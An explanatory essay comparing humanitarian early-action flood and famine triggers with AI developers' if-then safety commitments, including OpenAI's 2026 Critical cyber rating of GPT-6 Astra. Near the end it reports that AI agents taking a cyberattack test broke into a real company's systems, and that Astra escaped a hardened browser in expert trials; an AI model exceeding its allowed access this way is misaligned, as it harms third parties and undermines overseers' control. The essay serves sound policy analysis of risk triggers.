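# Designing pre-agreed triggers for AI risk responses: what humanitarian early action can teach

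## What is a pre-agreed trigger, and why compare AI with disaster relief?

A pre-agreed trigger is a rule, set before a crisis, for acting on an observation or forecast. It specifies what to measure, the value that prompts action (the threshold) and the response. Relief agencies use such rules to send help before a forecast flood or drought does its main harm, a practice they call anticipatory action. Since 2023, several AI companies have published similar promises, known as if-then commitments. They promise that if one of their models has a particular dangerous ability, they will have certain safeguards in place or stop certain activities.

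Both practices are meant to keep people from waiting until harm is obvious before they act on a warning. Relief agencies have a longer record of this failure, and the literature on anticipatory action often cites the Somali famine of 2011.

### Eleven months of warnings in Somalia

The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the US government funds, and a food security unit under the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization both watched for famine in Somalia. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012) reports that they produced 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to agencies and donors between August 2010 and July 2011. The warnings grew more specific. In an alert on 15 March 2011, later quoted by the nutrition network ENN, FEWS NET predicted "localised famine conditions" in the south if the worst-case assumptions came true. It also warned that even average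 rains would leave food supplies critical until May or June.

The UN declared famine in two regions of Somalia on 20 July 2011, after 11 months of warnings, and in four more over the next two months. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) cites an estimate of 258,000 deaths. The deadliest period had probably passed by the time the UN declared famine, according to *Facing famine*, a study of how Somalis lived through it.

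Donors responded far more to the declaration than to the warnings. The joint appeal for Somalia had collected $309 million by 20 July and $625 million by 20 August, so more money arrived in that month than in the previous seven. The agencies had not increased the amount they requested, either. Seal and Bailey report that the agencies thought a bigger appeal was politically unrealistic.

Better forecasts would probably not have changed this. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) concludes that preventable food emergencies are likely to persist without incentives for early action, however good the warnings are. Drawing on interviews with 30 donor, agency and early-warning staff, Bailey explains that an official who releases money for a crisis that never arrives has made a traceable mistake with taxpayers' funds, while one who waits shares the blame with every other donor and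 often escapes it. Bailey therefore recommends funds that pay out on pre-agreed triggers, because the decision is then made at a calmer moment and no longer rests with that official.

Somalia is a less clear-cut argument for triggers than it first appears, though. Seal and Bailey list five conditions for a timely response: agencies must be present, have access to the people in need, have enough money, have the capacity to deliver, and be safe from prosecution. Somalia had serious problems with all five. The World Food Programme had pulled out of the south in January 2010, and al Shabaab, the armed group that ran the worst-hit areas, then banned it. Aid workers feared prosecution under US anti-terrorism law if supplies reached the group. An automatic payout in March 2011 would have solved the funding problem, and perhaps some of the politics around it, but it would not have restored access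 or changed the law. Seal and Bailey claim only that such triggers "may also offer some potential".

### The three parts of anticipatory action

*The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) traces anticipatory action to this gap between warning and response. Researchers linked to the Red Cross provided its early blueprint in *Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015), which proposed a system that would release money and start work automatically when a forecast reached a set probability. The design has three parts, which practitioners now usually call the trigger, the plan and the finance.

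The trigger is a forecast probability of a defined event at a defined lead time (the time between the trigger firing and the harm). It requires a forecast with some skill in that place, and many regions don't have one.

The plan matches actions to the forecast. Planners first rule out actions that nobody could finish in time. A short-term forecast doesn't give a community time to build a drainage canal, for example, but a seasonal forecast gives volunteers time to clear an existing one. Planners then rule out actions that cost too much given the probability of the event. A low probability might justify a flood drill but never an evacuation. The remaining actions go into a standard operating procedure, which states the forecast level, the action, its cost and the person or body responsible. Assigning responsibility in advance is more important than it may seem. In England and Wales, 86% of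 the emergency responders who received a trial rainfall alert in 2008–2009 called the alerts useful, but only 59% reported acting on them. Many were still working out what their own organisations' plans were.

The finance comes from a fund that donors fill beforehand, which pays out as soon as the forecast arrives. Everyone involved accepts in advance that some of the money will be spent preparing for floods that don't happen.

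The first pilots took place in Togo, where the German Red Cross set aside €50,000, and Uganda, where it set aside €100,000. In Togo, the Red Cross could build on a simple existing system in which volunteers watched colour-coded river gauges and notified villages downstream when the water upstream reached red. The Uganda pilot used a computer model, the European Commission's Global Flood Awareness System, and put its thresholds into operation in mid-2015.

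In Uganda, the forecast crossed the trigger threshold on a Thursday that November, and by Friday morning Red Cross teams were handing out supplies in Kapelebyong, some 300 km from the capital. The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *‘Humanitarian history’ made as Uganda Red Cross launches forecast-based financing for real* reports that 370 households each received soap, a pair of jerrycans and enough purification tablets to treat their water for a month, as protection against dysentery.

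Flooding followed, and *Ugandan early flood warning system triggers pre-disaster humanitarian action* (2015) calls the forecast correct. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2016), who had set the thresholds, are more cautious in *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*. They note that the region reported flooding after the trigger fired, but that the impacts were still being analysed. One success is weak evidence in any case, because the Ugandan disaster managers had agreed to tolerate acting in vain about half the time. November 2015 did show that the system could operate, since the forecast crossed the threshold and goods reached villages a day later without a new round of fundraising. By 2024, according to Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works* (2025), donors had $248 million in pre-agreed finance available, still a very small share of all humanitarian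 aid.

### The four parts of an if-then commitment

AI developers arrived at a similar approach separately. Companies first published such policies in late 2023, usually as "scaling policies" that tied stricter precautions to more capable models. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers urged the major companies to make if-then commitments. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the fullest early account of the idea. Karnofsky had helped to develop such policies in 2023. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI developer, and through her has a financial interest in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI.

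Karnofsky works through one example in detail, and it divides into four parts.

The first is the capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire capability. His example is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, such as a biological one. He provisionally suggests that the person might have a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%.

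The second part is the required safeguards. The developer may offer the model to users only in a form that reliably stops even a determined person from extracting such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run) securely enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not release or keep the model.

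The third part is evaluation, the tests that show whether a model has reached the threshold. The ideal test would give novices the model and some basic equipment, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with a group working without the model, but nobody can run that test. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as biology questions, and reason that a model that fails these would fail the harder task too. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous ability. Karnofsky therefore allows for a buffer, so that safeguards become due when tests suggest the threshold is near, before anyone has shown that a model has crossed it.

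The fourth part is enforcement. The 2024 company policies relied on informing boards of directors and on plans for outside audits. Karnofsky expects that more will be needed in the long run, including regulation, because he doubts that voluntary promises will stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause that releases a company if a rival without such a commitment comes close to building a more capable model.

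### Where the two match

Most parts of one practice have a counterpart in the other.

| Part | Anticipatory action | If-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| What people measure | A hazard forecast, such as expected river flow | Tests of what an AI model can do |
| What fires the trigger | The forecast reaches a set probability | Tests suggest the model is at or near the capability threshold |
| What follows | Agreed help, such as water tablets or cash | Agreed safeguards, and delay if they are not ready |
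| Who pays | Donors, through a fund they filled beforehand | The developer, through safeguards and lost time |
| Who makes it happen | A named party in a standard operating procedure | The developer, with boards, auditors or regulators checking |

The match is weakest in the payment row, because pre-arranged finance has no direct equivalent in Karnofsky's scheme. The closest equivalent is advance planning. A company that expects to reach a threshold in some number of years can hire security staff now, so that the safeguards are in place when they are required. But a company can do too little of this preparation for a long time before anyone outside notices, whereas an empty relief fund is easy to spot.

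The incentives also differ. A flood trigger lets the Red Cross spend money that a donor has already committed, while an AI trigger may require the developer to hold back a product it has spent heavily to build. The Ugandan Red Cross also took its forecast from an outside body that had nothing to gain from a low reading, whereas developers under the voluntary policies of 2024 mostly judged their own models with little outside oversight. These differences all make it more likely that an AI trigger will fire too late or that the developer will explain it away.

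### Hits, false alarms, missed events and correct silences

A trigger either fires or doesn't, and the event either happens or doesn't. Forecasters put the four combinations in a table, which Coughlan de Perez and colleagues adapted for relief work in their 2015 paper. Each letter stands for the number of periods, such as days or seasons, in that cell.

| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
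|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | Hit (*a*) | False alarm (*b*) |
| Trigger stays silent | Missed event (*c*) | Correct silence (*d*) |

The Ugandan distribution of 2015 was a hit. Cases where a trigger is correctly not met get less attention, but they can take work too. *The Price of Preparedness* (Labeille and Kirby, 2026) describes a team in Turkana, Kenya, that spent six months preparing to send cash to 1,300 households. The threshold was never met, and no disaster came.

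Four measures come from the table:

- The hit rate is *a* / (*a* + *c*), the share of real events for which the trigger fired.
- The false alarm rate is *b* / (*b* + *d*), the share of periods without an event in which the trigger fired.
- The false alarm ratio is *b* / (*a* + *b*), the share of trigger firings that no event followed.
- The base rate is (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of all periods in which the event happened.

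The false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio have similar names but can differ greatly. In one British case that Coughlan de Perez and colleagues use, flooding followed 9 of 36 advisories, so the false alarm ratio, the share of advisories with no flood, was 27/36, or 75%. Suppose, for illustration, that those advisories fell within 1,000 days that also included 3 floods without an advisory. The hit rate, the share of floods that had an advisory, is then 9/12, also 75%. The false alarm rate, the share of flood-free days with an advisory, is 27/988, or under 3%. A forecaster could fairly say that the system rarely issues an advisory on a day without a flood, and a fire chief could fairly complain that three in four call-outs are for nothing.

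Both can be right because the base rate is low. Floods came on only 12 days in 1,000, so even a small error rate on the many days without floods produces more false alarms than correct ones. If floods were ten times rarer and the hit rate and false alarm rate stayed the same, about 97% of the alarms would be false. Anyone designing a trigger for a very rare catastrophe faces the same problem, however good the instrument.

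For AI, the table is harder to fill in. Handing out soap doesn't affect whether a river floods, so people can check afterwards which cell an alarm belongs in. Famine is less clear-cut. Bailey points out that donors who act early may struggle to prove they averted a crisis, since sceptics can always reply that the forecast overstated it. AI safeguards are meant to stop the event itself. If a developer locks down a model and no attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have been planning an attack, and the outcome looks the same either way.

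One way round this is to define the event as the model having the dangerous ability, regardless of what anyone does with it. A false alarm could then be a model that passed the tests because it had memorised similar tasks, and a missed event could be a model whose testers failed to draw out what it could do. These definitions are clear, and under them Karnofsky's buffer trades more false alarms for fewer missed events. But classifying real models this way requires knowing whether they have the ability, and nobody can run the experiment that would settle that. AI also has no equivalent of a long record of past seasons from which to calculate a base rate.

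The comparison with disaster relief could still show which features of a trigger, such as money set aside early or a named person who has to act, make people follow it when the warning comes. Each lesson needs its own test before it is applied to AI, because a method that works for floods, which return every few years, may fail for an AI capability that appears only once.

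## How do humanitarian agencies choose a trigger?

Planners choose a trigger by working backwards from harm. They ask how bad a flood has to be before people need help, and then whether any forecast can pick out such a flood early enough for the help to arrive. Agencies vary the details, but the work usually has six steps:

1. Define the danger level, the size of hazard at which serious harm begins, from records of past harm.
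2. List the forecasts that exist for the place.
3. Test each forecast against past events.
4. Find out how long each action takes.
5. Choose the forecast probability and lead time that will fire the trigger.
6. Write down who does what when it fires.

*Well-designed triggers support decision-making for anticipatory action*, by Amuron and Smith, gives a longer version for the Red Cross that ends with a map of the places to help first.

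Two flood triggers show the steps in practice. One is the Ugandan pilot of 2015. The other is a larger UN pilot on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh, which OCHA's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) set out in advance (OCHA is the UN's humanitarian coordination office). The Jamuna plan had two triggers, both tied to a river gauge at Bahadurabad:

- The readiness trigger fired if a forecast with 10 days' lead time gave more than a 50% chance that the flow would pass 100,000 cubic metres a second over three days. A flow that large comes about once in five years.
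- The activation trigger fired if the national five-day forecast showed the water rising to 0.85 m above the government's danger level.

### Where 0.85 metres came from

The government's danger level at Bahadurabad is 19.5 m. The river passes it about every two years, so agencies that set their trigger there would spend relief money on ordinary floods. Hassan (2021), who monitored the forecasts for the pilot, explains in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* how the agencies chose a higher level.

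In 2015, surveyors measured the heights of houses in part of Bogra district. Residents told them that a flood was at its worst once water came over their floors, because then they had to leave. That happened when the water was about 1 m above the government's danger level. Latrines and wells flooded sooner, which is when illness starts to spread.

The river records supported the same height. Based on 55 years of annual peaks, 1 m above the danger level was a one-in-ten-year flood. The agencies then lowered the trigger by 15 cm because the national forecast was typically wrong by 15–30 cm. The lower trigger would fire for some slightly smaller floods, but it would also fire for a one-in-ten-year flood when the forecast was slightly too low.

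The one-in-ten-year level depends heavily on which years go into the calculation. With data from 1991 to 2020 only, it is 20 cm higher. The river also passed the 0.85 m mark, a threshold meant for exceptional floods, in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020. Hassan suggests climate change and silt in the channel as possible reasons.

In north-eastern Uganda, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues had much less information, with only one river gauge in the pilot area and no flood model calibrated to the local rivers. They compiled the dates of past floods from Red Cross records, a disaster database and 3,726 newspaper articles, then compared them with modelled river flow. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile, a flow that the river exceeds on about one day in twenty. Modelled flow passed this threshold in 2010, 2011 and 2012, when people had reported floods, but not in 2013 or 2014, when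 nobody had. A much lower threshold would have counted years without a disaster as flood years, while one above the 99th percentile would have counted hardly any years at all. They acknowledge that they chose the threshold by eye.

### Testing the forecasts

Both teams had few forecasts to choose from, and both used the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which runs 51 versions of the weather forecast through a river model. The probability of a flood is the share of runs that produce one. For the Jamuna, GloFAS was the only openly available model with 10 days' lead time. Bangladesh's Flood Forecasting and Warning Centre adds a five-day forecast, but it gives a single expected water level without a probability, so only the readiness trigger includes a percentage.

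Hassan reports a check of the two triggers against records going back to 1987. Here the "event" is the water reaching the activation level.

| | Water reached the activation level | Water did not reach it |
|---|---|---|
| GloFAS reached the readiness level | 2 (1988, 2019) | 3 (1995, 2003, 2004) |
| GloFAS did not reach it | 3 (2013, 2016, 2017) | All other years |

The readiness trigger therefore had a hit rate of 2 in 5 (40%) and a false alarm ratio of 3 in 5 (60%). These scores are poor and very uncertain. With only five real events, the true hit rate could easily be 20% or 70%.

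OCHA listed the mismatch among the plan's known limitations and went ahead. This was reasonable because a false alarm at the readiness stage would waste some preparation but not release the main cash payments, and the activation trigger could still fire even if the readiness trigger had not. The Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN data team, also looked for thresholds at which both triggers would fire for the same flood, and the agencies used its analysis to revise the plan. They have since changed the readiness trigger, which now requires a one-in-ten-year flow, but the activation level is still 0.85 m, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025).

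### Letting the action set the probability

A back-test shows how often a trigger would have been wrong, but the acceptable error rate depends on what the agency plans to do. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues based their Ugandan method on this principle.

The team began with workshops where disaster managers discussed the costs and losses of three outcomes for each possible action: acting before a flood, failing to act before one, and acting when no flood came. Each manager then estimated how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. About a quarter would not accept a single evacuation in vain, so the team dropped evacuation. For the three remaining actions, the managers settled on a limit of about five in ten.

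The team then wrote down two durations for each action.

| Action | Days needed to carry it out | Days the benefit lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hand out jerrycans, soap and a month of chlorine tablets | 4 | 30 |
| Dig drainage trenches around homes | 4 | 90 |
| Bag food and vulnerable items and move them to high ground | 7 | 30 |

How long an action takes sets the lead time, so moving food to storage requires a seven-day forecast. How long its benefit lasts affects what counts as a false alarm. If the Red Cross hands out chlorine tablets and the flood arrives three weeks late, a forecaster would mark the forecast as wrong, but the method counts it as a hit because the families still have their tablets. The method also stops the trigger from firing again while the earlier help is still useful.

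Last, the team looked for a forecast probability that kept the false alarm ratio at or below 50%. They tested thresholds of 30%, 50% and 70% on 2,014 days of forecasts paired with gauge readings. So short a record contains few floods, so a bad trigger could look good by chance. To measure the effect of chance, the team cut the record into 60-day blocks and reshuffled them into 10,000 alternative histories. The false alarm ratio exceeded 50% in 24% of these histories with the 30% threshold, 19% with the 50% threshold and 18% with the 70% threshold.

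So the choice of threshold hardly mattered, as far as such a short record could show. In Uganda, the method mainly ruled out evacuation and showed that the other three actions would probably be tolerable at any of these settings. But the 50% limit may not mean much, since, as the team acknowledges, people often answer "50%" when they are unsure. The limit also covers only false alarms, so a trigger that fired correctly once in thirty years would pass however many floods it missed.

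MacLeod, Kniveton and Todd (2021) note in *Playing the long game* that humanitarian organisations have rarely carried out the formal method in full. They suspect that agencies lack the data on forecast skill, costs and losses, and that institutional inertia also contributes.

### What happened on the Jamuna in July 2020

The final step is to write down who does what, which takes one page in OCHA's plan. A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent logged the forecasts twice a day. When a forecast crossed a threshold, the team told the agencies by email and WhatsApp, and the agencies could start at once. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund, which had set aside $5.34 million, would send approval letters it had already prepared. The readiness trigger released money for preparation, and the activation trigger let the agencies spend the rest. The UN's most senior official in the country could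 call a meeting, but its purpose was to coordinate the work.

UN officials approved the plan on 26 June 2020. Three days later the river rose past the activation level, stayed there for 39 hours and fell back, but the agencies did not act. Hassan explains that activation required a forecast of at least 72 hours above that level. In the plan's main text, however, the 72-hour condition applies only to the readiness trigger, so the rule was open to interpretation even though it was stated in numbers.

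The readiness trigger was met on the afternoon of Saturday 4 July, when GloFAS forecast a 50% chance of a one-in-five-year flow after 14 July. The river was steady that day, and the national forecast showed it falling over the next five days. The fund made its allocation within four hours. Without a pre-agreed trigger, officials might well have waited until Monday.

The activation trigger fired on 11 July, when the national forecast showed the water crossing the threshold on 15 July. The water crossed it on 14 July and peaked two days later, so the five-day forecast in practice gave three days' notice of the crossing. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) records that the World Food Programme (WFP) began sending cash to households on 14 July.

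The agencies have kept using the system. The trigger fired again on 4 July 2024, and Yakubu Alhassan reports that the fund allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes. By May 2026 Bangladesh had 24 active frameworks of this kind for eight hazards, with $37.5 million set aside, according to the Anticipatory Action Technical Working Group's *Anticipatory Action Mechanisms in Bangladesh* (2026).

### The anticipation gap

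A plan may use two triggers for one flood because forecasts become more reliable as the flood gets closer, but less time is left to act. Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, call this a trade-off between confidence and lead time. They identify two other trade-offs, one between accuracy and simplicity and one between adaptability and consistency. All three are drawn from six interviews and 28 survey responses, which they don't treat as a representative sample.

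Sometimes no compromise between confidence and lead time is available. Suppose that a shelter takes four days to set up and that a cyclone forecast becomes dependable only two days out. Any trigger will then be either too late or too unreliable. Thompson and Gibbins call this an anticipation gap, and they see three ways to close it:

- Agencies can act faster, by automating the decision, storing supplies nearby or sticking to actions that take little time.
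- They can accept a less confident forecast, and with it more false alarms.
- Forecasters can improve the forecast.

Under the Jamuna plan, the agencies used the less reliable ten-day forecast only for inexpensive preparation, such as phoning households to check their mobile money accounts. With that done, WFP needed just three days to start paying people once the better forecast arrived. When the previous severe flood hit in 2019, cash from the same UN fund reached households 100 days after the peak.

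Thompson and Gibbins suggest extending this idea to a series of triggers, with staff checks and public information at low confidence and evacuation at high confidence. Some practitioners also want a stop rule, which would cancel the response if the forecast changed. The rule would need careful conditions, or agencies could start and stop with every new forecast.

Each extra stage can improve accuracy but makes the system harder to understand. One interviewee complained that when agencies pursue accuracy, only a handful of people understand the trigger, so everyone else blames it when something goes wrong. Another had knowingly chosen a less accurate scheme because the governments involved did not understand the complicated one. But a drought specialist found that combining several measures, such as late rains and low rainfall totals, let the agency respond to different kinds of drought. Thompson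 and Gibbins conclude that no single balance between accuracy and simplicity suits every case.

The Jamuna trigger was fairly simple, using one gauge for five districts, but it allowed people downstream about two days less time than they could have had. The July 2020 flood took 57 hours to travel some 185 km down the river from Noonkhawa to Sirajganj. Hassan recommends starting upstream and working down.

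### Automatic triggers and expert committees

An agency can also ask a group of experts to decide each time instead of using a fixed threshold. The Start Network, an international group of aid organisations, uses both methods.

Start Network's Start Fund uses a committee. A member organisation raises an alert, and the committee decides within 72 hours, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. Start Network's *Learning from Decision Making* says members receive a briefing one to three hours before the meeting, talk remotely for 30–60 minutes and vote. Using a committee lets the fund respond to threats that nobody can model well. Thompson and Gibbins give the examples of an expected disease outbreak in Madagascar and an expected surge of people crossing the border in Costa Rica.

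Start Ready, the network's other fund, covers hazards regular enough to model, such as river floods, cyclones and drought. Members must state in advance which scenario will release money, for which actions and in which places (Government Actuary's Department, *Start Ready*, 2022). When conditions meet the threshold, the fund pays immediately. According to the Anticipation Hub, its fifth annual pool opened on 1 May 2026 and covers ten countries.

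An automatic trigger's speed matters most when the hazard moves fast. A committee that took its full 72 hours would have used up three of the five days between the Jamuna activation and the flood's peak. For a drought that builds over months, the delay would hardly matter. Thompson and Gibbins add that committees may treat similar cases differently and are prone to the usual biases of group discussion. But committees can consider a recent conflict or a second disaster, which a river gauge cannot measure.

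The strongest pressure to use automatic triggers comes from finance. Insurers will take on a risk only if they can calculate it, and they can't calculate how a committee will vote. Because Start Ready's thresholds are fixed, the network could buy insurance against the pool running out of money, a first for a pooled fund of this type according to AidEx's *Aligning finance with forecasts*. For this reason, Thompson and Gibbins expect schemes to move towards fixed triggers as they grow. This is a good argument that fixed triggers are financially convenient, but they do not compare outcomes for the people affected, so it isn't evidence that fixed triggers help people more.

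The contrast is also less sharp in practice. Anticipation Hub's *Red Cross Red Crescent FbF Practitioners Manual* says that, ideally, "there are no more decisions to take" once the trigger is hit, but the Jamuna team still had a decision to make on 11 July. The five-day forecast could not show whether the water would stay high for three days, so the team consulted three longer-range models before confirming the trigger.

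### Bad luck and bad models

Even a carefully chosen trigger will sometimes give a result that doesn't match the actual need. Practitioners call this basis risk, and Thompson and Gibbins divide it into two types.

Type I is uncertainty about a single event. If a good forecast gives a 75% chance of a flood, the flood won't come one time in four, even though nobody has made a mistake. An insurer with many such triggers can average out the losses, but a village faces one flood at a time. If its own trigger isn't met before a flood, a correct trigger somewhere else doesn't help it.

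Type II is model error, where the 75% is itself wrong and the flood really comes half the time, or nearly always. This is a greater worry for the scheme's funders because averaging over more events doesn't remove it. The Jamuna level that the river passed in four years out of five looks like one example. Another came in 2016, when African Risk Capacity, a drought insurance scheme, failed to pay out for Malawi after its model used unsuitable data about what farmers had planted.

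It's hard to tell a good trigger from a bad one by experience, because either could produce three false alarms in a row. MacLeod and colleagues simulated seasonal forecasts, which give a trigger only one trial a year, and found that even a worthwhile system might need more than a decade to show its value with any certainty. In that time, an agency could easily abandon a good trigger or keep a bad one.

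The quicker way to find model error is to test the forecast on past events, and the test has to cover what the decision depends on. Weather services mostly check average performance on variables such as rainfall or temperature, but an agency planning for a heatwave needs to know how well the forecast predicts rare extremes, perhaps of heat and humidity combined. Thompson and Gibbins report that agencies do not routinely test their forecasts on the variable that matters to them, and often choose a forecast because it is available and its provider has a good reputation. They cite only three interviewees and one survey respondent for this, so it's unclear how widespread the problem is. AI developers face the same difficulty when they test their models with biology questions, which may not measure what the decision depends on.

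The Jamuna pilot shows how much the choice of test can affect how accurate a forecast appears. Pople and colleagues describe the pilot's forecasts as very accurate, which seems fair for the flood's general course. Hassan found that the national forecast was within 15 cm up to three days ahead but was wrong on both timing and height at four and five days, the range that the activation trigger relied on.

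The agencies also had to decide which unions (the smallest local government areas) to help. Their mapping tool predicted that 133 would suffer serious damage, and the flood centre's map later showed 129. Although the totals were close, the counts for individual districts differed. The tool predicted 24 unions in Kurigram and 55 in Jamalpur, while the flood centre's map showed 41 and 39. Without a field survey, Hassan could not tell which map was more accurate.

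## How do AI developers and governments choose their triggers?

AI developers also start from the harm they want to prevent. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets its danger level at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to tracking any AI ability that could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, if testers can measure the ability and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to undo. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research.

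At this point a flood planner would look for a number, such as the 0.85 m on the Jamuna. OpenAI describes what a model would be able to do instead. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold, and these are the two for cyberattack:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal |
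| Why it matters | Attackers could do far more of what they already do | One person could cause a catastrophe, by methods that defenders have not seen |
| What must follow | Strong security, and safeguards before release or large-scale internal use | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified the standards that safeguards and security must meet |

Words like "many" and "reasonably hardened" leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, says the High threshold is vague and the Critical one seems "extremely high". A model reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published it.

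People therefore have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. This resembles the Start Fund's committee more than the Jamuna's river gauge, except that the people deciding work for the company whose product the decision could delay.

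Other developers have similar policies. METR, the research organisation that introduced the concept in 2023, counts twelve companies with one in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The policies differ even on whether cyberattack needs a threshold. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version set one at the point where a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Anthropic's May 2025 version had formal thresholds for weapons and for AI research, but listed cyberattack only as an ability to keep investigating. Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause.

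### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly avoided defining dangerous abilities themselves. Their triggers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. A common rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵ operations.

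Above that threshold, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. The EU Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to comply. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers based on what their models can do, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

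California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It sets the same compute threshold but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

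The three laws determine which companies must have a trigger, but they set no capability threshold and let each company choose its own trigger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements, but OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI 2026). California counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's figure for economic damage is over a hundred times higher.

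Compute gives a long lead time as a trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, months before anyone could test the finished model. But it is a poor measure of danger, and a fixed compute threshold tends to produce more missed events and more false alarms over time. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could give models new abilities with less training than before, so a model below the threshold today may do what only a much larger one could do a few years ago. Meanwhile, cheaper chips put a growing number of ordinary models above the threshold.

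Compute has the same weaknesses as the Jamuna's ten-day forecast, which the agencies used only to release money for preparation. Similarly, governments can reasonably use compute to decide who has to write a plan and report incidents, but it would be a bad reason to stop a particular model.

### The first "Critical" rating

In 2026 one of the company triggers fired in public. The model was GPT-6 Astra, and the threshold was OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack.

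| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High for cyberattack |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out the Critical level for Astra, and pauses some internal work on the model |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
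| 17 November | OpenAI publishes its safety report on the GPT-6.2 models, also rated Critical |
| 1 December | The UK AI Security Institute publishes its own test of both Astra models |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the rating. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model may have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a private version of the test from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

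Irregular, an outside security firm, also found a large improvement in work it did with OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

Taken literally, the first Critical criterion requires flaws of every severity in *many* hardened critical systems, but the expert trials that OpenAI describes involved only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI didn't wait for evidence from more systems. This reflects well on the process, because a company that wanted to avoid responding could have argued for months over the word "many".

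### What the rating required, and what OpenAI did

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security would be good enough. OpenAI must also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, better protection for Astra's weights and monitoring of everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet those controls. By 1 September it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks.

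OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to secure its training systems. It says it did this because of an earlier incident, not involving Astra, in which AI agents taking a cyberattack test broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's stated reason for the pause was therefore not the framework, although the framework requires a similar halt.

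Neither post mentions the halt clause. On a generous reading, the controls of 7 August were the missing standard, so OpenAI met the condition for resuming work when it announced the problem. On a strict reading, all development of Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written down a Critical standard, so a partial pause was not enough. The clause is loose enough to allow both readings. It requires OpenAI to specify a standard, but nobody outside the company has to approve it.

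Relief planners would see a more basic problem, which is that OpenAI had agreed only to work out a response once the Critical trigger fired. The agencies in the Jamuna case already had their actions, budgets and approval letters when their trigger fired. OpenAI had known since April 2025 that it would need a response for the Critical level, and it had already specified detailed safeguards for the High level. As it was, 27 days passed between the first public warning and the release.

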